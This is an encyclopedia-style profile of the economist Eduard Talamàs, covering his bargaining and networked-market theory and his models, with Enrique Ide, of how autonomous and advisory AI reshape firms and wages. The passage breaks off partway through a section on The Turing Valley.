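# Eduard Talamàs, economist of bargaining, networks and artificial intelligence

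## Training, academic posts and research interests

Eduard Talamàs is an economic theorist at IESE Business School in Barcelona. He studies how people and firms arrive at prices and wages, and since 2023 much of his work has been about how artificial intelligence affects firms, jobs and pay. He builds mathematical models of small imaginary economies, specifying who is in them, what they know, what they want and what they can choose, and then proves what must follow. His conclusions, such as how wages will move, therefore depend on those assumptions.

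Economists of AI cite Talamàs mainly for a model he built with Enrique Ide, a colleague at IESE. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025), published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, one of the leading journals in economics, adds AI to an existing theory of firms in which junior staff pass the problems they cannot solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. Earlier waves of automation mostly affected work that someone could write down as a set of rules. The model helps economists reason about machines that do work that can't be reduced to rules, such as much of what lawyers and consultants do, and about how firms reorganize around those machines.

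*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), which deals with inequality and the policies that might limit it, cites all three of Talamàs's AI papers with Ide. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) cites the first of them, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. Other works that cite that paper include one by Xu, Wang, Chen and Xie on openness and competition among AI foundation models, and one by Hasan, Oettl and Samila on generative AI and the design of organizations.

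Talamàs also co-wrote *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025), which examines what would happen to companies if anyone could use a "datacenter full of geniuses", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Aaron Chatterji was chief economist of OpenAI when the chapter came out, though OpenAI did not support the work. The chapter is one of sixteen studies in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a collection edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek about economies where machines think at least as well as people.

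### Career

Talamàs took his first degree, in economics, at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, then a one-year master's at the Barcelona Graduate School of Economics. An older IESE biography, copied by the course directory Coursalytics under the title *Eduard Talamàs*, dates the first degree to 2004–2008, the master's to 2008–2009 and the start of his Harvard doctorate to September 2010.

Talamàs finished at Harvard in 2017 with a dissertation, *Bargaining in Markets*, written under Benjamin Golub, an economist who works on networks. The first of its three chapters is fairly pure game theory, about "simple games", in which every coalition of players either wins or loses. The other two are about markets where people choose whom to bargain with, and they led to his later papers on prices and wages in networks.

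He spent the next two years as a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Warren Center for Network and Data Sciences, where the economist Rakesh Vohra hosted him. In 2019 he joined IESE as an assistant professor. He spent the autumn of 2020 away from IESE as a research associate at the Cambridge Institute of New Economic Thinking, where Matthew Elliott hosted him.

In their papers on AI, Ide and Talamàs thank two people who trained Talamàs. They thank Golub in the *Journal of Political Economy* paper and Vohra in the July 2026 version of a later paper, which they first circulated in 2024 as *The Turing Valley*.

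IESE lists Talamàs as an assistant professor in its economics department and a research fellow of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists. He is also a research fellow of the Barcelona School of Economics, where he did his master's when the school had a different name. The school's *Faculty and Researchers* lists both him and his IESE colleague Xavier Vives.

In 2022 *Poets&Quants*, a news site about business schools, put Talamàs on its annual list of the 40 best MBA professors under 40. The accompanying profile (Bleizeffer, 2022, in *2022 Best 40-Under-40 MBA Professors*) opens with a student from his Global Economics course who had always struggled with the subject but was finally starting to understand it. Talamàs told the site that he first wanted to teach at a business school after seeing what an MBA did for some of his best friends.

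### A wage negotiation, as a theorist sees it

Three ideas appear in all of Talamàs's work, and a single negotiation can introduce them. Suppose a baker, Marta, is discussing her daily pay with the owner of a small bakery. One baker working alone there makes €350 worth of bread a day, after the cost of flour and electricity. A second baker adds €250, and Marta, as the third, would add €150. She would add less even if she is as good as the other two, because all three would have to share one oven.

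That €150 is the *marginal product of labor*, the extra output from one more unit of human work, in this case a baker's day. The average is higher, since three bakers would make €750 worth of bread between them, or €250 each. An owner who paid Marta €250 based on that average would lose €100 a day by hiring her.

So the owner will pay no more than €150. The lowest wage Marta will accept depends on her *outside option*, which is what she would get if the negotiation failed. Suppose a hotel kitchen has offered her €100 a day. If no other baker is looking for work, the owner's outside option is to carry on with two bakers and gain nothing. Any wage between €100 and €150 leaves both of them better off than walking away, so they have €50 to divide. If they split it evenly, Marta gets €125. If the hotel raises its offer to €120, only €30 is left to divide, and an even split gives her €135. She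 earns €10 more for baking the same amount of bread.

This account takes the hotel's offer as given, but a theorist of wages has to explain that offer too. The hotel set it by bargaining with its own cooks, who may well have the bakery as one of their outside options. Each wage depends on the others, so the theorist has to work them all out together. He looks for an *equilibrium*, a state in which nobody gains by changing their own choice and, in a model of a market, supply equals demand.

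Without the hotel, a town might have ten bakeries like this one and 29 bakers. At €125 a day every owner wants three bakers, which makes 30 jobs, so one owner is a baker short. He offers a little more to lure one away, the owner who loses her does the same, and the bidding goes on until the wage reaches €150, where a third baker costs as much as she brings in. At that wage, no baker can find better pay at another bakery. An owner who offered less would lose his staff, and one who offered more would pay more than he needed to.

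Competition, rather than bargaining, now sets Marta's wage. Her outside option is €150 at the bakery down the street and her marginal product is also €150, so there is nothing left to bargain over. Chatterji and colleagues start from this competitive benchmark when they write about AI, with the wage reflecting the marginal product of labor and the price of machine intelligence reflecting what another unit of it adds. With one bakery, one hotel and one baker, the benchmark is a poor guide and the outside options matter a great deal. Much of Talamàs's early research is about markets in between, where people have some alternatives but cannot deal with everyone.

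Equilibrium also matters for interpreting the evidence on AI. If Marta alone gets a program that plans the day's baking and cuts waste, anyone can measure how much more she produces. But if all ten bakeries get it, owners may want more bakers or fewer, people change jobs, and the wage changes for everybody, including bakers who never use the program. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) said they built a model partly because firms and workers are still trying AI out, so the data cannot yet fully capture its equilibrium effects.

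### From wages to AI

In the 2022 interview, Talamàs told Bleizeffer that he studied how prices form in different markets. "My main interest is understanding how wages are formed," he said. He added that for most people, negotiation is key and outside options are crucial. He wanted to know what determines those options in different markets, how investments such as an MBA shape them, and whether people make those investments efficiently.

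Marta's case helps with the last of these questions, which is less obvious than the others. Whether people train as much as they should can depend on jobs they never take. With a single bakery and a hotel that offers her €100, Marta is considering a pastry course that would cost her €12 a day, spread over the years, and raise what she adds at the bakery from €150 to €170. The course is worth taking because it creates €20 of value for €12. But if the hotel doesn't value pastry skills, her outside option stays at €100, and an even split of the larger gain raises her wage only from €125 to €135. She would pay €12 to earn €10 more, so she doesn't take the course. If the hotel does value those skills and raises its offer to €120, her wage at the bakery rises to €145. She then receives the full €20 the course creates, so she enrolls.

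AI does not come up in the interview. His published work at that point was in game theory and the theory of markets. A bibliographic database lists three articles by him in *Games and Economic Behavior* between 2018 and 2020: one on simple games, one on why prices differ across a network, and one titled "Free and perfectly safe but only partially effective vaccines can harm everyone".

His first AI paper with Ide followed in December 2023, nineteen months after the interview. IESE now lists the economic effects of AI first among his research subjects, ahead of organizational economics, bargaining and networked markets. In slides for a conference that Austria's central bank co-hosted in Vienna in May 2025, Ide and Talamàs gave the "essential idea" of the new program as AI's scalability leading to reorganization. An expert can use her knowledge only during her own working hours, and firms have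 organized themselves around that shortage. A trained AI system can run on every available computer at once. If its knowledge is good enough to be useful, the old arrangement of jobs no longer makes sense, and wages change along with the jobs. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Talamàs 2026), a talk for a January 2026 conference, began from the same premise, that machines are no longer limited to following rules someone has written down.

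The question of what decides a person's pay has carried over from the earlier work, and the database entry also has a 2025 conference paper from outside the AI series, "Robust Market Interventions". But the AI papers rely mainly on a different one of the three ideas. The bargaining papers model offers and refusals one by one, so outside options are central. The AI papers assume competitive markets, where wages depend on what human time adds to production. In the latest version of *The Turing Valley*, for instance, Ide and Talamàs ask when better AI raises the marginal product of labor and when it lowers it.

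Outside options still matter in Talamàs's work on artificial intelligence, where some of them belong to machines. Computing power that can do a whole job by itself has a valuable alternative use, so anyone who wants its help must pay more for it. Computing power that can only give advice lacks that alternative, so its help is cheaper and the people who use it keep more of the gain. Ide and Talamàs give this as one reason for their finding that AI limited to advice most benefits the people who know least.

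## How outside options set prices and wages in networks

Marta's wage and the wages of the hotel's cooks depended on each other, and explaining wages through such links can become circular. In his job market paper, *Nash Bargaining with Endogenous Outside Options*, Talamàs (2018) gives the example of MBA graduates who ask Wall Street for a certain salary because Main Street pays it, while Main Street pays it only because Wall Street does.

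Outside options alone do not determine who gets what, as an example with three types of people shows. An A and a B can create 100 together, a B and a C can create 80, and no other combination creates anything. Each person can join only one venture, and new people of every type keep arriving. Suppose that As get 40, Bs get 60 and Cs get 20. A B can truthfully tell an A that any C would give her 60, and tell a C that any A would. Nobody can do better given what the others get. The same reasoning holds if Bs get 70, As 30 and Cs 10, or if Bs get 30, As 70 and Cs 50.

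### The Nash rule and what counts as a threat

The *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is a rule for dividing a gain between parties, given what each would get without agreement. It picks the division that maximizes the product of their gains. If A and B would each get nothing without a deal, an even split of their 100 gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, while a 60–40 split gives only 2,400. The version Talamàs uses allows for differences between people:

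maximize (u_A(s_A) − u_A(y_A))^p_A × (u_B(s_B) − u_B(y_B))^p_B, where s_A + s_B is at most 100.

Here s is a person's share, y is what she could make alone, u measures her satisfaction from money and p is her bargaining power. Someone who dislikes risk gets a smaller share. For example, if A's satisfaction grows with the square root of her money while B cares only about the amount, the rule splits 100 into 33 for A and 67 for B.

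Talamàs follows the *outside option principle*, which Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky derived in 1986. Under this principle, the parties evenly split their gains over what each could make alone, and a rival offer only sets a minimum. With no other offer, Marta would get half of €150, or €75. Because the hotel offers her €100, the bakery has to match it, and she earns €100. The earlier even split gave her €125 because it measured her gain from the hotel's offer. A hotel offer of €60 would make no difference, because nobody would believe her threat to take it.

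Talamàs supports the principle by citing laboratory experiments and a 2018 study by Jäger and colleagues, who found that wages barely responded to sharp increases in unemployment benefits. If most workers would never choose unemployment over their job, higher benefits shouldn't raise their pay.

### The bargaining game

The principle takes rival offers as given, so Talamàs built a game in which other negotiations determine them. In each period, the market contains one active person of each type, and a randomly selected one makes a proposal. She chooses her partners and offers each a share. If they all accept, the group leaves the market with the agreed shares; otherwise, they all wait for the next period.

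Waiting is risky because, at the end of each period, every active person has a small probability q of having to leave with only what she could make alone. This bargaining friction gives people a reason to accept a decent offer. When somebody leaves, another person of the same type takes her place, so the market is *stationary*, meaning that next period's opportunities are the same as today's. A person considering whether to refuse an offer therefore doesn't have to work out how refusing would change the market.

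Each type then has a cutoff, the smallest share she will accept. A proposer offers her partners exactly their cutoffs and keeps the rest. For people who care only about the amount of money and can make nothing alone, the cutoff is

w = (1 − α) × (the most she could keep as proposer), with α = q / ((1 − q)p + q),

where p is now her chance of being the proposer. If q is 2% and the three types are equally likely to propose, As and Bs accept anything above 48.5 and Cs anything above 29.7. An A who proposes to a B keeps 51.5, a small reward for going first. As q shrinks toward zero, that reward disappears and the payoffs approach 50, 50 and 30.

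The equations have many solutions when q is exactly zero, including the circular ones. In the August 2019 version of the paper, Talamàs proves that they have only one for any positive q, however small. He also describes the payoffs as the friction vanishes. Each person gets the most she can justify by the Nash rule in some venture without citing her own outside option, provided that everyone else there gets at least her own equilibrium payoff. A B can't justify a demand for 60, because without pointing to a rival she can justify only 50 from an A and 40 from a C.

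The proof also provides a way to calculate each person's share. Under the Nash rule, if one person's share is larger in one group than in another, so is the share of anyone else who belongs to both groups. So at least one group is the favorite of all its members. In the example, that group is A and B, because A has no alternative and B prefers half of 100 to half of 80. Neither can credibly threaten to leave, so they get 50 each. B then won't accept less than 50 in any deal with C. An even split of 80 would give her only 40, so C has to give her 50 and keep 30.

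### Why shocks spread down the market

Suppose B and C become able to create 90 instead of 80. Half of 90 is 45, which is less than the 50 B can get with A, so C still has to give B 50. C keeps the whole increase and gets 40. But if A and B become able to create 110 instead of 100, they take 55 each. C now has to give B 55 out of 80, which leaves her 25. C's income therefore depends on a venture she has no part in, while A's income does not depend on C.

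This holds only for changes too small to alter the order of the ventures. If B and C could create 120, they would split it evenly, and A would have to offer B 60 and keep 40.

In longer chains the effect changes sign at each step. Talamàs gives the example of a restaurant trade where a chef creates a value of 100 with a maître d' and 80 with an ordinary manager, while a cook creates 60 with the maître d' and 50 with the manager. Chefs and maîtres d' get 50 each, managers 30 and cooks 20. If a boom in luxury tourism raises the 100 to 104, chefs and maîtres d' gain 2 each. Managers lose 2 because they have to pay chefs more, and cooks gain 2 because managers can then demand less.

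"Top" here means the most productive ventures. Talamàs proves that when workers pair off with firms and differ only in skill, one worker becoming more skilled never changes the pay of anyone who is still more skilled than she is. For example, an employer bargaining with an excellent engineer gains nothing by threatening to hire a mediocre one. If workers differ only in how much they dislike risk, or only in bargaining power, effects instead run from the lowest-paid upward.

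He also suggests that more sorting of skilled workers into productive firms, and less skilled workers into the rest, could disconnect low wages from high ones. Such sorting can split the market into separate blocks that share no employers, so a change in one block does not spread to the others. This is a theoretical possibility, and he does not estimate how much of any country's inequality it explains.

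### One good at several prices

*Price Dispersion in Stationary Networked Markets* (Talamàs, 2019) applies much the same game to buyers and sellers of a single good. A network specifies who can trade with whom, which may depend on who knows whom. Here people want to settle because they are impatient, rather than because they risk having to leave.

Every trader has a cutoff price. A buyer who gets to propose goes to the seller with the lowest cutoff among those she can reach, and a seller goes to the buyer with the highest. A trader's other contacts don't affect her bargaining power, because a threat to trade with one of them is not credible. A buyer's cutoff is a weighted average of her own value for the good and the lowest cutoff among her sellers. As traders become very patient, nearly all the weight moves to the seller's cutoff.

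In his main example, a seller with zero costs can reach a buyer who values the good at 100, a seller with a cost of 20 can reach a buyer who values it at 60, and both sellers can reach a third buyer who values it at 50. The first pair trades at 50 and the second at 40, in each case halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. Alone with the zero-cost seller, the third buyer would pay only 25, but that seller can get 50 from the first buyer, so she buys from the higher-cost seller at 40. The same good sells at two prices, and in each part of the market one pair of traders sets the price for everyone.

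If the higher-cost seller also gets to know the 100 buyer, the two prices merge at 50. But in another of his examples, one extra link changes the prices from 65 and 55 to 65, 60 and 56. New contacts never widen the gap between the highest and lowest price, but they can increase the number of prices. This complicates George Stigler's remark that price dispersion measures ignorance in the market.

The closest earlier model is Mihai Manea's from 2011, where traders meet at random. As Talamàs describes it, a trader may have to bargain with any of her contacts, so her bargaining strength depends on how many useful ones she has, and the price in each part of the market depends on the ratio of buyers to sellers. Manea also assumes that every possible trade is worth the same, and in his model missing links alone can make prices differ. When traders choose whom to approach, prices differ only if links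 are missing and values or costs also vary. Choice seems the better assumption for a firm that knows its suppliers, and random meeting for people who meet by luck.

### Assumptions and rival models

The results in both papers depend heavily on the assumption that people who leave the market are steadily replaced. Having ten buyers for every seller would normally push prices up. In these models, a new seller replaces each one who leaves, so scarcity matters only if the modeler lets it change how often each side gets to propose.

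If the A, B and C example had only one person of each type and no replacements, C would end up with nothing whenever B chose A. She would therefore bid as much as 80 for B, and A would have to match her. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* analyzes such a market, with one seller and two buyers. The principle predicts that the seller gets either half the high buyer's value or all of the low buyer's, whichever is larger. With values of 100 and 80, that is 80. But if players can react to the whole history of offers, any price from 50 to 100 is possible in equilibrium, however patient they are.

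Talamàs avoids that problem when people match in pairs, because he can prove that history plays no role in any equilibrium of his game. For ventures of three or more people, he has to assume that history plays no role. He also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's values and preferences, and that the value of a venture doesn't depend on which others form, so two restaurants in his example never compete for the same diners.

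In a separate line of work, Rong and Tang (2026), in *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks*, propose a different rule for a fixed set of buyers and sellers. To find what A and B could each get without the other, they delete the link between them and look for an outcome in the remaining market that no pair would want to abandon. A and B then split evenly whatever their deal adds to those outside options, as Marta and the bakery did. With one A, one B and one C, this rule gives B between 80 and 90, A the rest of the 100, and C nothing. Talamàs's 50, 50 and 30 therefore apply to busy markets with a constant flow of newcomers, and are a poor guide to a single deal among three people.

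### Investments, coalitions, vaccines and subsidies

Marta's pastry course raised the question of whether people invest enough in themselves when they will have to bargain over the returns. In *Bargaining Foundations for Price Taking in Matching Markets*, Elliott and Talamàs (2025) study this question for people who invest before looking for partners. They define a *price taker* as someone whose investment doesn't change her potential partners' payoffs. She keeps all the value she creates, so she has the right incentive to invest. Marta was in this position only when the hotel valued pastry skills too. Elliott and Talamàs show that everyone becomes a price taker as bargaining frictions vanish, provided that there is always a minimal amount of competition. Without that competition, a constant flow of newcomers may not be enough to make everyone a price taker, even if people are extremely patient.

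Talamàs's earliest journal article, *Fair stable sets of simple games* (2018), is about power rather than prices. If any two of three parties can form a government, there are three outcomes in which two parties share power equally and the third gets none. Moving from one of these outcomes to another never benefits a majority. Under any other division, at least two parties have less than half each, and both would gain by splitting power evenly between them. These properties make the three outcomes a *stable set*, which is fair because it treats identical parties alike.

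Some voting systems have no fair stable set, and in 1978 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley asked which systems have one. Talamàs gives a partial answer for systems built out of smaller ones, such as a US presidential election, which combines state electorates and the Electoral College. He shows how to combine fair stable sets of the parts into one for the whole system. So if the whole has none, at least one of its basic building blocks has none either. He leaves open whether a system can have a fair stable set when one of its building blocks has none.

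Talamàs and Vohra also study how people choose partners in a 2020 article on epidemics, *Free and Perfectly Safe but Only Partially Effective Vaccines Can Harm Everyone*. The article starts from the familiar worry that people who feel protected take more risks. In the model, one person's risky contacts also make such contacts more attractive to others. A partly effective vaccine can therefore make the network of contacts much denser, and the extra infections can outweigh the protection. This result shows that such harm is possible, not that any actual vaccine has caused it. An earlier version, *Go Big or Go Home*, discussed the search for an HIV vaccine.

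Talamàs continued to work on markets after he turned to AI. *Robust Market Interventions* (2024), written with Galeotti, Golub, Sanjeev Goyal and Omer Tamuz and revised as recently as June 2026, studies taxes and subsidies in a marketplace with many powerful firms. When a phone maker raises its price, firms that sell earbuds for the phone lose customers too. Each firm ignores the losses its price causes the others, so people buy too little of everything. A government, or a marketplace operator such as Amazon, could correct this with subsidies if it knew how demand for each product responds to every price. With 1,000 products, it would need a million numbers, and most of its estimates would be poor.

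The five authors arrange those numbers in a matrix and look for its main patterns, which are combinations of price changes across many products that account for much of how demand behaves. If a few patterns are strong enough, a condition they call *significant structure*, errors in the individual numbers barely distort them. The authority can then base small subsidies on those patterns and be nearly certain of raising the total gains of firms and consumers. The direct gains go to the firms, and consumers end up about as well off as before unless the authority shares the proceeds through separate transfers. The authors prove that in some markets with this structure, no subsidy scheme can reliably give consumers any fixed fraction of the money spent.

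## The model of AI in firms built with Enrique Ide

Enrique Ide joined IESE in 2020, a year after Talamàs, with a doctorate from Stanford's business school. According to his IESE faculty page, he focuses on how organizations cope with disruption, including whether established firms can shut out more innovative rivals. The *Journal of Political Economy* published *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, by Ide and Talamàs, in December 2025, two years after they circulated the first draft.

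### Tacit knowledge and the knowledge hierarchy

An experienced lawyer may see that a clause will cause trouble without being able to state the rule she used. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that people know more than they can tell, and economists call such know-how *tacit knowledge*. Since nobody can write it down as rules, you learn whether someone can solve a problem only by having them try, which takes some of their time. AI can pick up this knowledge because it learns from examples.

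In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano showed that when production depends on tacit knowledge, firms make the best use of experts' time by forming a *knowledge hierarchy*. Less knowledgeable *workers* try every problem first and pass the ones they can't solve to more knowledgeable *solvers*. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

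Ide and Talamàs start from a version of this model with at most two layers per firm. Each person has a fixed amount of knowledge, z, between 0 and 1. She can pursue one project a day. Each project poses a problem whose difficulty is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If her knowledge exceeds the difficulty, she produces one unit of output; otherwise she produces nothing. So z is also the share of problems she can solve alone.

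A worker who gets stuck can ask a solver. Each question takes a fraction h of the solver's day, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A team of n workers sends up n(1 − z) questions, which fill the solver's day when the team has

n(z) = 1 / [h(1 − z)] workers.

If h is 1/2, a solver can answer two questions a day. She can support two workers who know nothing, or eight who solve three-quarters of their problems alone. Better workers therefore allow bigger teams. A solver's knowledge matters more in a bigger team, so the best solvers work with the best workers.

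In the paper's main example, knowledge is spread evenly across the population and h is 1/2. Before AI, people with knowledge below about 0.76 are workers and the rest are solvers. Average output is 0.69 a day, compared with 0.50 if everybody worked alone.

Competition leaves firms with no profit, so a worker earns what she produces with help, minus her share of the solver's pay. Someone at the threshold between worker and solver must earn the same in either role, which fixes her pay at 0.81. The least knowledgeable person, with z = 0, shares a solver at that threshold with one colleague. They produce 1.53, of which the solver gets 0.81 and each worker gets 0.36. The most knowledgeable person leads about 8.5 of the best workers and solves every problem they send her. The team produces 8.47, each worker gets 0.81, and she keeps 1.58.

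### AI that can work alone

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that all have the same knowledge, z_AI. Each needs one unit of *compute*, or computing power, to do what a person with that knowledge does in a day. Ide and Talamàs assume there is only one AI system because any computer can run the best one, so compute is used for that one. The agents are *autonomous*, meaning they can pursue projects as well as give advice.

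Compute is abundant relative to human time, so there are more agents than people can team up with. Some agents must therefore work alone, producing z_AI each on average, and competition pushes the rent of every agent to that amount. Projects are even more abundant than compute, so there is always useful work for people and nobody is unemployed.

People who know exactly as much as AI always lose. A firm can rent a perfect substitute for them at z_AI, so they also earn z_AI, which is what they would produce alone. Before AI, everyone in the example earned more than they would have produced alone.

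Who else loses depends on whether AI is *basic*, with the knowledge of someone who was a worker before AI, or *advanced*, with the knowledge of a former solver. With a basic AI that solves 42.5% of problems, people with knowledge below 0.425 remain workers, those between 0.425 and 0.53 work alone, and those above 0.53 are solvers. The threshold for becoming a solver was 0.76 before AI, and it falls because cheap AI agents increase the demand for people who can answer questions.

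The most knowledgeable solvers, those above 0.70, leave their human teams and supervise AI agents instead. The remaining human workers get help from people between 0.53 and 0.70, who all know less than any previous solver did. The least knowledgeable person and her colleague now produce only 1.07 together. Their solver takes 0.53, so each gets 0.27 instead of 0.36. Although neither of them works with AI, they earn less because they keep a slightly larger share of a much smaller output.

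A promotion needn't bring a raise either. Someone with knowledge of 0.55 moves from worker to solver, and her pay falls from about 0.66 to 0.57. Only people above about 0.61 gain. (A 2025 draft of the paper puts this line at 0.48, which conflicts with its own wage formulas. A person at 0.48 would be working alone, and everyone who works alone earns less than before.)

A solver who supervises AI earns n(z_AI) × (z − z_AI). The most knowledgeable person now leads about 3.5 agents, which produce 3.48 with her help and cost 1.48 to rent, so she earns 2.00, up from 1.58. With an advanced AI that solves 85% of problems, she would lead 13.3 agents, pay 11.33 in rent and still earn 2.00. The agents' rent equals what they could produce without her, so she keeps the full value of the two hard problems she solves each day.

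Advanced AI moves people in the opposite direction. Everyone up to 0.85 is now a worker, including the people between 0.76 and 0.85 who used to be solvers. AI advises workers below about 0.35, human solvers help the other workers, and people above 0.95 supervise AI agents. A worker advised by AI earns z_AI × (1 − 1/n(z)), which for the least knowledgeable person is half of 0.85, or about 0.43.

People with knowledge levels below about 0.63 or above about 0.95 gain, and those in between lose. Many in the lower group who gain have a less knowledgeable adviser than before. A worker at 0.30 used to get help from a solver at 0.89 and now relies on an AI at 0.85, but the advice costs so much less that her pay rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The least knowledgeable people start to gain once AI can solve about 71% of problems, slightly before it counts as advanced.

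Basic AI also reduces the size of the largest team from 8.5 to 3.5 and almost doubles the number of two-layer firms. Advanced AI raises the size of the largest team to 13.3 and eliminates the least productive firms. Some of the biggest firms then consist of one human and a group of AI agents, a pattern other economists have called "scale without mass".

Ide and Talamàs prove that total human pay always rises under these assumptions. In the example, it rises by about 10% with basic AI but only 3% with advanced AI. A more knowledgeable AI is more useful, but it also costs more to rent.

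### AI that can only give advice

*Non-autonomous* AI can be a solver but not a worker, because the technology isn't good enough or the law forbids it. Most of the compute then goes unused, so its rent falls to zero. A worker who relies on AI solves every problem that AI can solve and keeps all the output, so she earns z_AI however little she knows.

The table compares daily pay in the example, worked out from the same wage conditions.

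| | Least knowledgeable | Most knowledgeable | Average pay | Ratio of highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | 0.69 | 4.4 |
| Basic, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 7.5 |
| Advanced, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 4.7 |
| Basic, non-autonomous | 0.43 | 1.56 | 0.70 | 3.7 |
| Advanced, non-autonomous | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.87 | 1.5 |

When AI is not autonomous, the least knowledgeable people get free advice from it and don't compete with it for production work. The most knowledgeable do worse than with autonomous AI because they lose their cheap AI workers and their advice competes with free advice from AI.

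Total output is nevertheless higher with autonomous AI, since compute that would otherwise sit idle can do useful work. Ide and Talamàs conclude that governments face a trade-off between output and inequality when they regulate AI's autonomy. They don't estimate the size of this trade-off for any real economy.

In the example with advanced AI, average human pay is 0.87 without autonomy and 0.71 with it. The owners of compute, who earn nothing when AI can only advise, gain more than the entire increase in output that autonomy brings. With basic AI, people as a group earn more if AI is autonomous. A limit on autonomy could therefore lower people's income at first and raise it later, as AI improves. A government that could tax the owners of compute and share out the proceeds could do better than by either limiting autonomy or allowing it untaxed, because autonomous AI produces more to share,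 but the model includes no taxes.

Most real products fall between these two extremes. Ide and Talamàs give the example of Harvey, a legal AI tool that can review documents but can't argue a case in court. They suggest reading the model as a guide to AI's average autonomy across the economy, and that actual effects will fall somewhere between its two sets of predictions.

### Novices, experts and entry-level jobs

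Ide and Talamàs also use the two kinds of AI to explain why studies of AI at work seem to contradict each other. In many experiments, the least experienced people gain most. Garicano's *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) summarizes one by Cui and colleagues at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Among 4,867 software developers, those who used an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the assistant and gained more from it.

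Studies of hiring tend to find that AI favors experts. Berger and colleagues (2024) found that US job advertisements for basic white-collar work fell after ChatGPT came out, while those for managerial and specialist work rose. Payroll records show a similar pattern by age. 杨, 陈 and 姜 (Yang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) cite a study of data from the payroll company ADP in their ShanghaiTech University report *当 AI 越来越聪明* ("As AI gets smarter and smarter"). Between October 2022 and September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 6% in the jobs most exposed to AI but grew by about 8.5% in less exposed jobs. No other combination of age and exposure showed a decline.

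Ide and Talamàs argue that the experiments mostly test AI as an adviser, while the hiring studies reflect the effects of AI that does routine work. The experimental results would then match the predictions for non-autonomous AI, and the hiring results those for basic autonomous AI. In slides for a November 2025 event at the Bank of Spain, they proposed that researchers measure how much an AI system can do by itself, which they called its "Action Quotient", as well as how clever it is.

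This is a plausible explanation, but the studies differ in other ways too. An experiment gives people a tool without changing their jobs. Hiring data also reflect how firms reorganize, as 杨 and colleagues point out. To isolate the effect of autonomy, researchers would need to compare two AI systems with the same knowledge but different freedom to act.

The payroll figures fit the basic model only in part, because in that model AI changes people's roles and pay but never leaves them without work. Young people might be moving to less exposed jobs, which are growing, but age is also only a rough proxy for knowledge. A study of résumés and job postings by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) fits the model better. In firms that adopted generative AI, junior employment fell mainly because the firms hired more slowly, while they promoted more of their existing staff. The model similarly predicts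 that basic AI leads to fewer people in worker roles, with the best workers moving up.

Other evidence is weaker. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey in which lawyers working on mergers said AI had freed junior colleagues for client work and legal analysis. The ShanghaiTech report cites the same survey as a sign that juniors are losing the routine tasks they used to train on. Both could be true, but the model can't show the long-run harm from losing that training, because each person's knowledge is fixed in it.

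The ShanghaiTech report mainly uses the model to trace what happens as AI improves from knowing nothing to knowing everything. It identifies people in the middle as the group most in need of support, since AI catches up with them next. It recommends limits on autonomy only as a temporary cushion, alongside training and redistribution. Several of its charts are sketches rather than calculations. One shows inequality rising as non-autonomous AI improves, which conflicts with Ide and Talamàs's finding in the original paper that introducing such AI reduces inequality in pay.

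### When compute exceeds the available work

All these results assume that there is always another project to pursue. At the same Bank of Spain event, Garicano, whom Ide and Talamàs thank for fundamentally shaping how they presented the paper, asked what would happen if compute outgrew the available work. Some machines would then be idle even if AI were autonomous, so the rent of compute would fall to zero.

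Garicano argued that in that case, the key choice becomes whether AI is autonomous. If a very capable AI can only advise, the result is a "Great Compression", in which everybody works with AI and produces the same. If it is autonomous, people who know less than AI stop working, and only the most knowledgeable benefit. Once AI surpasses nearly everyone, humans contribute nothing, a case Garicano labeled "Full dystopia (or utopia?)".

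Ide and Talamàs reach a similar result in an extension of their model. When compute exceeds the available projects, everyone less knowledgeable than AI becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people specialize in the problems AI can't solve. If people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, an AI with a knowledge level of 0.85 would put 85% of them out of work. In the main model, the same AI raises the pay of everyone whose knowledge level is below 0.63.

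The difference comes from what happens to a project when a person doesn't take it. In the main model, nobody else would have pursued it, so anything she produces is a gain. If projects are scarce, an idle machine would have taken it and succeeded more often than she could alone. With the AI's help, she would only match what the machine can do without her.

Garicano also argued that as long as compute has a price, autonomous and non-autonomous AI lead to similar outcomes once AI is very good, because both end up working alongside people. That claim seems too strong when applied to pay. In the example with AI at 0.85, the least knowledgeable person earns twice as much when AI can only advise. The gap would remain even if AI could solve almost every problem, because half of what she produces would still go to rent on an autonomous adviser.

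Which case is more realistic depends on whether the supply of useful projects keeps growing faster than compute. Ide and Talamàs take that supply as given, so their model can't predict whether or when the work would run out.

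## Later models of uneven AI abilities and global work

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* measures what a person or an AI knows with a single number, so whoever has the higher number can solve every problem the other can. Real abilities are more uneven. An AI might diagnose an illness better than most doctors but explain it badly to the patient. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs split knowledge into two dimensions. The July 2026 version focuses on AI with *jagged capabilities*, meaning it is better than humans in one dimension and worse in the other, and examines how human pay changes as this AI improves.

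### What people earn when AI goes first

The first draft used healthcare as an example because good care requires both an accurate diagnosis and clear communication with the patient. Suppose that AI is better at diagnosis, doctors are better at communicating with patients, and all doctors know the same things. A case goes well only if whoever handles it is good enough at both.

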